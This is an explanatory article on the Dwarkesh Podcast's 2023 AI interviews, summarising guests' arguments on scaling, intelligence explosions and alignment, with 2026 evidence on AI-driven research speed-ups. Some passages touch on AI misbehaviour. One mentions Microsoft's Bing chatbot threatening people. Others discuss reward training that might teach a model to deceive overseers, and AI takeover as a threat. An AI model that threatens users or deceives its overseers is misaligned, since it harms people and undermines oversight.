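# The Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023: how an interview show turned to AI

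## The podcast's origins, its 2023 AI interviews and its audience

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, is an Indian-born writer who lives in San Francisco. Patel started the show in 2020 as a student, under the name The Lunar Society, and his early guests were mostly economists, historians and technologists. In 2023 he released eight interviews about AI with people who were building it, funding research on its dangers, or arguing that it would end badly. The guests included people from three of the leading AI companies: the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-founder of DeepMind.

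### From a dorm room to a full-time job

Patel recorded the first episode in his dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin, where he was studying computer science. He was 19, the pandemic had moved his classes online, and he was bored. He wrote to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, to say that three of Caplan's books had changed his views. After a friendly exchange, he asked for an interview. This account comes from a New York Times profile, which Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026) quotes at length. Caplan assumed that a podcast already existed. In *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), from the business magazine of the financial technology company Mercury, Patel said that it did not yet have a name.

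The name Patel settled on came from the Lunar Society of Birmingham, an 18th-century dining club whose members included James Watt, Joseph Priestley and Josiah Wedgwood, and had little to do with AI. In *The Lunar Society*, an early page for the show, he described interviews with "economists, scientists, and philosophers about their big ideas". A typical early conversation, which the guest announced in The Roots of Progress' *The Lunar Society with Dwarkesh Patel*, was about the "great stagnation", the idea that technological progress has slowed since about 1970.

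Small grants kept the show going. Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the networking company Meter, asked what it would cost for Patel to work on the podcast and his blog full time for six months. Patel said $10,000, which he thought was high, since he was living with his parents. A month later he received a small grant from Effective Ideas, a project that backed new bloggers, and the economist Tyler Cowen gave him another through the Emergent Ventures programme. Accounts differ on when Varanasi made his offer. According to The New York Times, Varanasi wrote to Patel when Patel had one episode and a couple of blog posts. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, a post from about August 2024, Patel places the offer around his graduation in December 2021, when the show had been running for more than a year and had a few hundred listeners.

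Even with the money, Patel did not expect to keep doing the podcast. He moved to San Francisco and began building demos of a "GPT wrapper", a product built on OpenAI's language models, and kept telling himself he would stop after the next interview he was excited about. "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years," he wrote. If those two years began at his graduation, they included most of 2023.

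Patel's income that year came from several sources. In April he asked listeners for paid subscriptions, in notes that survive in Chartable's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The notes to the July episode carried an advertisement for coffee. He ran the Amodei interview in August without an advertisement and asked people to pay whatever they felt it had been worth to them. The notes to the Christiano interview in October included a recruitment notice from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Its co-chief executive had been Patel's first guest of the year. Nothing suggests that this connection changed the questions Patel asked, but the show was plainly close to the small world of AI safety funding.

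The interviews stood out mostly because of how much Patel read beforehand. He spent a week preparing for Caplan because he could hardly believe that Caplan had agreed, and he kept the habit. He later said he chose guests by whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparation. Before interviewing Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, he programmed a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. He told Mercury that most of the reading never comes up in the conversation.

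The recordings are long. Patel's interview with the researcher Carl Shulman took seven or eight hours (his notes to its two parts give different figures), and he released just under six. He published a full transcript of every AI interview in 2023. He wrote that his AI interviews became "far better" after he worked out his own position in an essay, *Will scaling work?*, which he published at the end of that year.

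### Eight interviews out of twenty

The dates and running times below come from the episode feed, as copied in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dwarkesh Podcast*.

| Date (2023) | Guest | Position at the time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Holden Karnofsky | Co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy | 1 h 56 min |
| 27 March | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | 48 min |
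| 6 April | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer and researcher on AI risk | 4 h 3 min |
| 14 June | Carl Shulman, part 1 | Researcher on the long-run effects of AI | 2 h 44 min |
| 26 June | Carl Shulman, part 2 | As above | 3 h 7 min |
| 8 August | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 1 h 59 min |
| 26 October | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | 44 min |
| 31 October | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 3 h 7 min |

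AGI, which appears in Legg's job title, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The guests set different thresholds for AGI, so their predicted dates are not always comparable.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* lists 24 posts for 2023. Four are essays or announcements and 20 are interviews, counting Shulman's two parts separately. Eight of the interviews are about AI, and they make up about 18 and a half of the year's 41 hours, or 45 per cent. Patel also moderated a debate on AI safety between Yudkowsky and George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur. The debate is missing from the show's present archive, but it appears with the date 17 August 2023 in a 2024 copy of the feed on the podcast directory Chartable.

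Most of the podcast's 2023 interviews were about subjects other than AI. Patel talked to the historian Richard Rhodes about the atomic bomb, to Sarah Paine of the Naval War College about grand strategy, and to Dominic Cummings, once chief adviser to a British prime minister, about why governments fail. Other guests included the investor Marc Andreessen; Brett Harrison, who had run the American arm of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX; and Jung Chang, who wrote *Wild Swans*. AI still came up repeatedly. Rhodes spent about six minutes comparing it with the Manhattan Project. The interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, opens with the question of whether winning mathematics competitions requires AGI, and Cummings and Patel discussed Bismarck's career as an example of a misaligned AI.

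The podcast turned to AI in the spring of 2023. None of the late-2022 episodes had AI as its main subject, and after the Karnofsky interview the show went back to land taxes, immigration and FTX. From Sutskever at the end of March to Christiano at the end of October, seven of eleven interviews were about AI. The November episodes were all about history and politics.

Much of what the guests argued about is hard to follow without the vocabulary they shared. The systems they had in mind were mostly language models, which learn chiefly by next-token prediction. The model is given a stretch of text, predicts the next piece, and is corrected slightly after each attempt. Scaling means improving such models by training them with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Better algorithms also help, so forecasters often count effective compute, which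 is computation adjusted for those improvements. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a company with the same chips has doubled its effective compute. An intelligence explosion is what might follow once AI speeds up AI research, because the research yields better AI, which speeds up the research again.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when nobody can check what it is doing. The standard tool in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to invent. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to find out what it is computing, so that people don't have to rely on its answers alone.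 Alignment researchers most want to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the future from humans.

### The change of name

Patel writes in *The mission* that The Lunar Society became the Dwarkesh Podcast because people kept mistaking it for a show about cryptocurrency, whose enthusiasts like to say that prices are going "to the moon". He gives no date for the change, and no announcement of it seems to survive.

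Other evidence narrows down when the show changed its name. In February another interview show, Infinite Loops (2023), introduced Patel as the host of The Lunar Society. He was still welcoming guests to The Lunar Society in March and April, and the notes to an interview with him, *Dwarkesh Patel* (2023), used the old name on 15 June. On the Dwarkesh Podcast page for the 12 July episode, the coffee company's discount link ends in "lunar". This is weak evidence that the old name was still in use, since the sponsor could easily have kept the same link after the change. The show therefore changed its name after the middle of June, probably before the end of the year, and released at least its first four AI interviews under the old name.

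The episodes' titles have changed too. Patel released the Amodei interview as "Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress", but it is now titled "The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough". The Sutskever interview's original title listed topics from AGI to spies and Taiwan, and its current one is about next-token prediction. It is safest to identify episodes by guest and date, because the current titles are a poor guide to how Patel presented the interviews in 2023.

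### Who was listening in 2023

Nobody seems to have published an audience figure for 2023. In a post, Patel says he had a few hundred listeners around the end of 2021 and "hundreds of thousands" in about August 2024, but he does not say when the growth came. Other remarks in the post suggest that it came late. About a year earlier, around the summer of 2023, Varanasi had told him, half joking, that the $10,000 was one of the great regrets of his life, because it had led Patel to waste his talents on a tiny podcast. The Sutskever and Yudkowsky interviews were out by then.

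The only dated view count for a 2023 AI episode comes from Mercury, which reported that Sutskever's had over half a million views on YouTube. That is a lot for a technical conversation, but the article was published in February 2024 and updated that August, so the views had between 11 and 17 months to build up, and some must have come from people who found the show later. The count also excludes people who read the transcripts, and Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Patel interviewed in 2024, reports that almost nobody who watches the podcast also reads them. AI was not obviously the main draw, since in 2024 Patel named Sarah Paine as his most popular guest, based on an October 2023 interview about war and strategy.

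Writing from the time is better evidence, though there is less of it. The June notes that still called the show The Lunar Society highlighted Andreessen, Cowen, the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and the philosopher William MacAskill as guests, but left out Sutskever and Yudkowsky. Whoever wrote them did not yet think of Patel as an interviewer on AI. The AI episodes were circulating among people who already cared about the subject. The transcript of the Yudkowsky interview appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, and users of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, went through the Hotz debate point by point. Miessler (2023) reviewed the debate on a personal blog within a week, in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, and found it fun but frustrating, with most of the time spent on heated argument.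 Posts like these show that engaged people were listening closely, but not how many others were.

The strongest evidence from 2023 itself is probably the guest list, which shows the host's standing with the people he interviewed. Within seven months, senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave interviews to a host in his early twenties who had no job in the field, and two of the best-known thinkers on AI risk each spoke with him for more than three hours. Mercury adds that the Amodei interview is part of the congressional record, which would suggest that the podcast reached well beyond San Francisco, but does not say who put it there or when.

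Press attention came afterwards. In The New Yorker in March 2024, Andrew Marantz compared the podcast's place among people who fear AI to that of Joe Rogan's show among martial arts fans. His article appeared less than five months after the Christiano interview, so it bears on 2023 more directly than later coverage in major outlets. TIME put Patel on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, and The Economist called him "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" in April 2025. By the time of the TIME list, he had also interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg and Tony Blair, so it is unclear how much of the recognition was for the earlier work. It is also unclear how much that work contributed to the millions of subscribers that Caplan, in *My Dwarkesh Story*, credits to the show in 2026.

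In 2025 Patel and the researcher Gavin Leech turned the interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, which consists mostly of extracts from the podcast. It adds explanations that the recordings often lack, with side notes on what a parameter or a model is and diagrams of what goes into training a model, as Patel and his friends describe in a conversation on the podcast. Its publisher, Stripe Press, saw lasting value in the interviews but already had ties to the podcast. Its parent, the payments company Stripe, had advertised there in 2024, and Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison had been a guest. The extracts come from both 2023 interviews and later ones, including those with Hassabis and Zuckerberg.

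## Forecasts built on economic and biological data: Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman

Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, neither of whom built AI systems, argued mostly from records of how other things had grown, including the world economy, computer chips and animal brains. Their forecasts are not fully independent. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, and in his interview he cited Karnofsky's account of economic history as the closest parallel to what he expected from AI.

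### Karnofsky's most important century

In his Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky said that if people build AI that can do everything humans do to advance science and technology, thousands of years of change could fit into a short period, and the result might then stay fixed for a very long time. That would make this century the most important in history, since it would be the last chance to shape the outcome. He put the odds of such AI arriving by 2100 at better than even.

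The mechanism comes from growth theory. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more resources, and for most of history more resources meant more people. This loop makes growth accelerate, and the simplest projection of past growth reaches an infinite rate this century. Karnofsky did not expect that to happen by default, because the loop stopped working a couple of hundred years ago, when people began to get richer instead of having more children. AI that produced ideas would restore the loop, because extra resources would buy more computers to do the thinking that extra people used to do.

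He also argued, following the economist Robin Hanson, that the present rate of growth cannot last. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support a vast number of economies as large as today's. Patel asked what would happen if growth slowed to 0.5 per cent. It would then take about 32,000 years to run out of atoms, instead of 8,000. Karnofsky replied that a few centuries at 2 per cent, followed by slower growth for ever, would still make the present a strange time to be alive.

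Patel doubted that a strange century had any bearing on when AI would arrive, and Karnofsky agreed that the growth argument does not predict AI. He used it to answer people who dismiss the idea because it sounds crazy. If uncontroversial facts put this century among the 80 or so most significant, it starts with a chance of just over 1 per cent of being the most significant, and much less evidence is needed to reach 10 or 30 per cent. The forecast itself depends on what AI can do, and here Karnofsky pointed to recent systems such as Minerva, a language model that got difficult mathematics problems right about half the time with little specialised training.

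He took most seriously the objection that AI might do nearly everything in research but still depend on humans or slow physical experiments for one step, which would slow the rest of the research. He answered that the loop needs only a few fields, mainly AI, chips and energy, and that a huge population of artificial scientists would look for ways around any obstacle, for instance by simulating experiments. This answer works only if the AI is already as inventive as a human scientist.

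Patel also asked whether Open Philanthropy's giving might do harm, and brought up its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky, speaking from memory, thought he had made it in 2016, and the episode's notes give the same year. Open Philanthropy's grant page (2017) and Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* both date it to March 2017. OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on the money.

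Karnofsky accepted that OpenAI had sped up AI and added to the hype, which left less time to prepare. But he thought it had also set some good precedents, and that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. The transcript garbles his verdict on the grant, though he seems to have counted it among the better ones. He gave no example of a decision that his board seat had changed, so listeners had little to judge his answer by. According to the grant page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, and they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both Amodei and Christiano were guests on the show later in 2023.

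### Shulman's intelligence explosion

Karnofsky described the loop in outline. Five months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman tried to put numbers on it.

Shulman began with chips because they have the best records. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compares the results of research with the effort behind it. In Shulman's summary, computing per dollar rose about a millionfold over the period, while the labour behind the improvements rose 18-fold. A millionfold is about 20 doublings and 18-fold is about 4.2, so computing per dollar doubled nearly five times for each doubling of labour. Patel remembered the annual growth rates as 35 per cent and 7 per cent, which give about 4.4 doublings.

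Economists usually read these numbers as bad news, since it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same pace. Shulman argued from the same numbers that progress would speed up if AI did the research. Twice the computing would then mean twice as many researchers, but the next doubling of computing would need only about 16 per cent more labour than the last, so it would come sooner.

The same reasoning applies to software, where he expected the loop to start. A better chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve chips already in use, but a better algorithm can improve every machine at once. He guessed that each doubling in software takes 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the one before. That return is worse than the one for chips, but the increase is far below the 100 per cent at which the surplus disappears.

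The loop could start before AI matches people at everything, though a small productivity gain, such as the 0.1 per cent a fax machine might add in an office, would not be enough. Shulman was looking for the point at which AI adds about as much to research as the human researchers do, as if a company had doubled its staff. Software progress might then double effective compute every four months instead of every eight. The AI could still be worse than people in many ways and make up for it in quantity, with thousands of copies doing one employee's work or writing billions of practice problems that nobody would pay humans to write. AI with every human ability would come much later, "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

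This approach began with Shulman's earlier work. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had developed it into a full report on how fast such a takeoff might be, with a model that lets readers enter their own assumptions. The simplest version of the arithmetic starts with three assumptions: the first software doubling takes eight months, each later one needs 30 per cent more effort, and the workforce doubles each time.

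| Software doubling | Effort needed (first = 1) | Workforce (first = 1) | Months taken | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2nd | 1.3 | 2 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 3rd | 1.7 | 4 | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| 4th | 2.2 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.8 |
| 5th | 2.9 | 16 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| 10th | 10.6 | 512 | 0.2 | 22.5 |

Each doubling takes 65 per cent as long as the one before (1.3 ÷ 2), so the infinite series adds up to 8 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 23 months. At a steady eight months per doubling, the first five alone would take 40 months.

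An infinite number of doublings in 23 months is impossible, and the example produces that result by leaving things out. Most importantly, it assumes that AI does all the research from the first day. If AI did half of it, doubling the AI workforce would enlarge the total by only 50 per cent, and the second step would take 6.9 months instead of 5.2. The example also treats research as pure labour, although by the tenth step a doubling takes about five days, which is less time than it takes to train a large model once. Finally, it leaves out physical limits. Shulman did expect software gains to run out on any given stock of chips, but only after the systems had become "wildly super intelligent".

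### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that the loop would start. He suspected that five or ten people at OpenAI or Anthropic produce most of the real advances, in which case a tool that writes code for everybody else would change little. He guessed that OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, for example, spent most of his time managing people and coming up with ideas, which a coding assistant would not help with.

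Shulman accepted that some researchers are worth more than ten average ones. But he said the field learns a great deal from experiments, and a lot of the work is engineering. Researchers at the leading companies had told him that AI did not help much with their core work in 2023, though it saved them time on tasks outside their specialism. He also conceded that the stronger the bottlenecks are, the more of the gains arrive late, when AI can do the hardest parts of the job too.

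The other objection was reliability, and Shulman himself gave an example. A self-driving car with ten times the accident rate of a human driver is close to worthless, even though it needs no driver, because the insurance would cost more than the wages it saves. Patel pointed out that the model was circular, since AI is supposed to become reliable because AI research speeds up, but research won't speed up until AI is reliable. "I mean this is why we're not there yet," Shulman replied. He expected to get there because companies were adding computation so fast that ordinary progress, with humans doing the research, might be enough to start the loop.

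### Brains and the ten-year forecast

The research group Epoch had traced the computation used in AI since the early 1950s. Shulman said it had grown by perhaps 24 factors of ten. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010 and the rest in the 13 years since, at about four times the earlier pace.

Nobody knew how much computation AGI would take, so Shulman spread his probability roughly evenly over the plausible range. That range ran from a tiny fraction of an insect brain's computation to a brute-force repeat of evolution, which has produced intelligence at least once. He estimated that the current build-up of computing power would cover about half of the remaining range in ten years or so, and therefore gave that period about half of his probability, assuming that AGI is possible at all.

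Shulman thought spending on AI training would eventually have to grow more slowly. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, at $50 million to $100 million. Shulman was sure that somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run, and he thought existing chip factories could support one costing $100 billion. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories, and beyond that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. If the increase in spending failed to produce AGI, progress would become a "slow grind", so he thought AGI was much more likely to arrive in the next ten years than in any later decade.

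The even spread is a choice, and the answer depends on where the range begins and ends. If the high end were ten orders of magnitude higher, the same build-up would cover a much smaller share of the range. Shulman needed an independent reason to think that adding computation produces intelligence, and he found one in biology.

Neuron counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel show that the human brain is much as one would expect for a primate brain of its size. It is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans also have a longer childhood in which to learn. Shulman compared this to training a bigger model for longer. If brain size and learning time account for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, then human intelligence did not depend on a rare design that engineers might take centuries to find.

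Patel asked why other animals did not take the same route. Shulman answered that learning usually brings an animal too little benefit for the time and energy it takes. A small animal with an even chance of dying every three months would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a 30-month childhood. A large brain also needs a lot of energy, which in a famine might be more useful to the immune system. Humans were an exception because language and technology made learning more useful, and because large groups could retain what they learned. Small groups sometimes could not, and people in Tasmania, cut off from the mainland, lost some of their fishing techniques. These obstacles do not apply to a neural network, since predators cannot kill it and the cost of training it rises roughly in proportion to how long the training lasts.

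This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks there must be a hard step between an ape and a person. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it is based on a single species and cannot show that today's training methods gain as much from extra computation as evolution gained from extra neurons. For evidence of that, Shulman relied on the record of AI, where failings that critics had called fundamental kept disappearing as models grew. The AI lab leaders who appeared on the show that year had more direct evidence on scaling.

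### A billion robots a year

Shulman thought many people could imagine very clever software on a server but not how it would change the world outside. He answered by estimating how many robots car factories could build. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and he estimated that if it built the same mass of robots instead, it could produce a billion human-sized ones. That is about right, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each come to 90 kilograms per robot. Manufacturers made a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year in 2023, so almost all of the capacity would come from converting car factories, as American car plants switched to making weapons in the Second World War.

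Until there were enough robots, people would do the physical work. An AI could watch through a phone camera and talk an untrained worker through a skilled job. Patel doubted that existing robots were dexterous enough for much physical work, and Shulman agreed that robotic hands were the scarcest part. He thought manufacturers made few partly because nobody had the software to control them.

He then asked how long such an industry would take to double. A factory normally pays for itself over about ten years. If it has to do so in one year, each robot's capital cost rises about tenfold. Shulman thought that mass production, better designs and eliminating most wages could cut costs by about as much, so the industry would double in under a year, and later in months. Faster copying is physically possible, since some algae-like bacteria double in a day on sunlight alone.

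This is the loosest part of his forecast. Matching the mass of cars does not supply the motors, sensors and materials that robots need, and the doubling time depends on two rough tenfold guesses cancelling out. It also assumes that the software explosion has already happened, so nothing up to late 2026 tests it.

### Evidence from 2026

The start of the loop is easier to test because Shulman described what it would look like. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

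The measure behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

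That is close to what Shulman described, a large speed-up from systems that still cannot do the whole job. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion.) The main weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of it on trust.

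The result gives less support to the simple arithmetic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher for progress to double. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

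Shulman had assumed that the equivalent of twice the staff would double the pace of software progress. By Cotra's rule, doubling the pace takes four times the staff. If that rule held in the worked example, and the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed, each step would take 92 per cent as long as the last instead of 65 per cent, and the series would add up to about eight years instead of 23 months. Cotra does not expect progress to be that slow. She thinks the speed-up is already large and could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would rule out further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. One year of faster progress is consistent with either a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress or a one-off increase in speed.

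By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment.

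Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The remark made the headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why Google's Gemini models had suddenly recovered. The two statements may be compatible, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory could need a lot of help from AI just to stay on its old trend. But Kavukcuoglu had a reputation to repair, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. The October report deserves more weight than his interview remark because it gives figures.

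Patel's guests are still debating the question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which he released on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, seven years after the end of Shulman's ten-year window. Erdil and Shulman disagree less than it appears from these dates, because Shulman expected the explosion to begin well before AI could do everything. Erdil could be right about 2040 even if research at Anthropic keeps accelerating for years.

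## Reports from inside the laboratories: Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg

Sutskever, Amodei and Legg had evidence that Karnofsky and Shulman lacked, because their companies trained large models and kept many of the results private. They also had a reason to sound confident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were competing for money, customers and recruits, and a company attracts all three more easily when its leaders expect rapid progress.

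### Questions they declined to answer

Patel interviewed Sutskever at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and asked him where there was still text that nobody had collected for training. "Obviously I can't answer that question for us," Sutskever said. He called the supply of data "still quite good" but said it would run out one day. He would not give a date for AGI either, partly because optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take.

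Amodei was just as guarded in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He did not expect a shortage of data to hold AI back. When Patel asked why, he said there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but that he shouldn't go into the details. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg argued that models would need some form of search before they could be truly creative. Patel asked whether Google DeepMind was therefore training its new models differently from GPT-4. Legg said he couldn't share much, but that the company was doing roughly what others did, with some tricks of its own.

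There were ordinary commercial reasons for this. Amodei said that Anthropic told its staff about training improvements only if they needed to know, so that very few people could leak all the improvements. But a listener cannot tell whether a company is protecting a solution or does not have one.

The guests are easier to believe when their answers didn't help their companies. Amodei said a government would succeed in stealing Anthropic's model if it made that its top priority. Legg thought DeepMind had sped up AI's capabilities, though he found it hard to say how much. Sutskever was less forthcoming about OpenAI's projection of $1 billion in revenue for 2024. He said the company could extrapolate from the growth of its products, and replied "Would you bet against AI?" when Patel objected that most exponentials don't last.

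### What a model can learn from predicting text

Patel put to Sutskever the common objection that a model trained to predict what people write can only copy people. Sutskever answered that predicting text very well requires some understanding of what produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and habits. A user can then ask the model what someone with far greater insight than any real person would do. Nobody like that appears in the data, but a model that has learned how people's characteristics affect their behaviour could extrapolate. Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

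Amodei gave examples of the first step. To continue the words "two plus two equals" correctly, a model has to solve the sum. To continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away without her seeing, the model has to keep track of Mary's mistaken belief about where the object is.

The second step is much weaker. A model may need to understand people to predict them, but that does not mean it can work out what someone wiser than all of them would say. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people", which mostly restates the claim.

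Legg accepted something like the first step and doubted the second. His 2008 thesis drew on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a perfect predictor of sequences and adds search and a reward signal, so Legg thought that with a very good predictor, much of the problem was already solved. But he said the models of 2023 could only blend what they had seen, for instance by writing Harry Potter as a Kanye West rap. As an example of real creativity, he cited Move 37, a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The program rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then found by searching ahead that it was very good.

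The strongest systems of 2026 do not settle this disagreement, because companies train them to predict text and then reward them for solving problems. That combination is closer to what Legg described, and Sutskever's claim about prediction alone has never been tested in isolation.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Patel first asked Amodei why scaling works. "I think the truth is that we still don't know," Amodei said. He tentatively suggested that language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones. Each tenfold increase in scale would then capture more of the tail. This might explain why bigger models are better, but he had no satisfying explanation of why they improve so smoothly.

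The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text on average, improves smoothly, and researchers could sometimes forecast it to several significant figures. The point at which a model would learn to code or do arithmetic was much harder to forecast. Amodei compared this to knowing the average weather but not the weather on a particular day.

If researchers only check whether a model's answer is right, it seems to learn addition suddenly. But the probability it gives to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then one in 1,000, long before the model answers correctly. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from how people score the test. Amodei did not think this explained how the model learns to add, and said he didn't understand the process at all.

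The laboratories' best data let them forecast a model's loss precisely, but not when a model would be able to do an accountant's job. Sutskever also said that the link between prediction accuracy and reasoning was complicated. For more specific predictions, the guests relied on their experience with earlier models.

Amodei first noticed the pattern while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where he added layers and data and trained for longer. He later saw it in game-playing and robotics. He also acknowledged his mistakes, such as wondering in 2020 whether language models needed much more scaling, since they already seemed to have grasped the essence of language. He accepted the basic logic of Shulman's intelligence explosion but distrusted any precise model of it.

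Amodei did not expect scaling to produce good values. "Its job is facts not values," he said of a model trained to predict text. Such training teaches the model what tends to come next, but doesn't determine what it should want.

### Proposals for keeping AI under control

Amodei thought serious worry was justified because models would eventually be powerful enough to destroy humanity if they tried, and developers were already bad at controlling them. He thought this was enough without the more detailed case for doom that Yudkowsky had made on the show in April. His example of poor control was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had called itself Sydney and threatened people. When Patel asked how likely alignment was to prove easy, hard or impossible, Amodei declined to give numbers and said he was more interested in what evidence would change them.

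Amodei hoped that interpretability would provide an independent check on how models behave. He compared the methods that make a model behave well to a training set in machine learning, the examples a model learns from, and interpretability to a test set, the examples developers hold back to check what it has learned. Like an X-ray, interpretability would show what a model might do in situations nobody had tried. He said developers should never train a model to look good on the X-ray, because the check would then no longer be independent.

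Patel doubted that understanding small circuits would reveal whether a model wants to kill people, since economists can study restaurants, tourism and baking in detail and still not know whether a recession is coming. Amodei replied that researchers might only need to recognise broad features, such as internal plans very different from what the model presents to the user. He compared this to brain scans, which he said can identify psychopaths better than chance. But he conceded that interpretability was nowhere near good enough yet.

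Sutskever also wanted to examine models' internal workings, as one of several checks. Developers would test behaviour too, and spend a lot of computation searching for cases where the model departs from what they intended. He expected the method that finally succeeded to use a small neural network, which people understand well, to study a large one that they don't. This is appealing because no human can read billions of parameters. But a small network may not recognise what a much more capable one is doing, and he did not say how it would.

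Legg proposed making the system reason about ethics. A person facing a hard moral decision can list their options, work out what each would lead to, and judge the results against their values, rather than act on their first impulse. Legg wanted an AI to do the same before every important decision, while people checked its reasoning. He thought RLHF on its own was unlikely to be robust, since it adjusts the model's first response at many separate points.

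Patel pointed out that people usually worry about an AI's values, which better reasoning does not fix. A model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, so he asked what would make it follow the right principles. Legg said that developers would specify the principles and check that the system followed them. Patel then asked whether rewarding a model for appearing to comply might teach it to deceive, and Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects". He proposed checking the reasoning instead, which helps only if the reasoning people read is what actually produces the decision.

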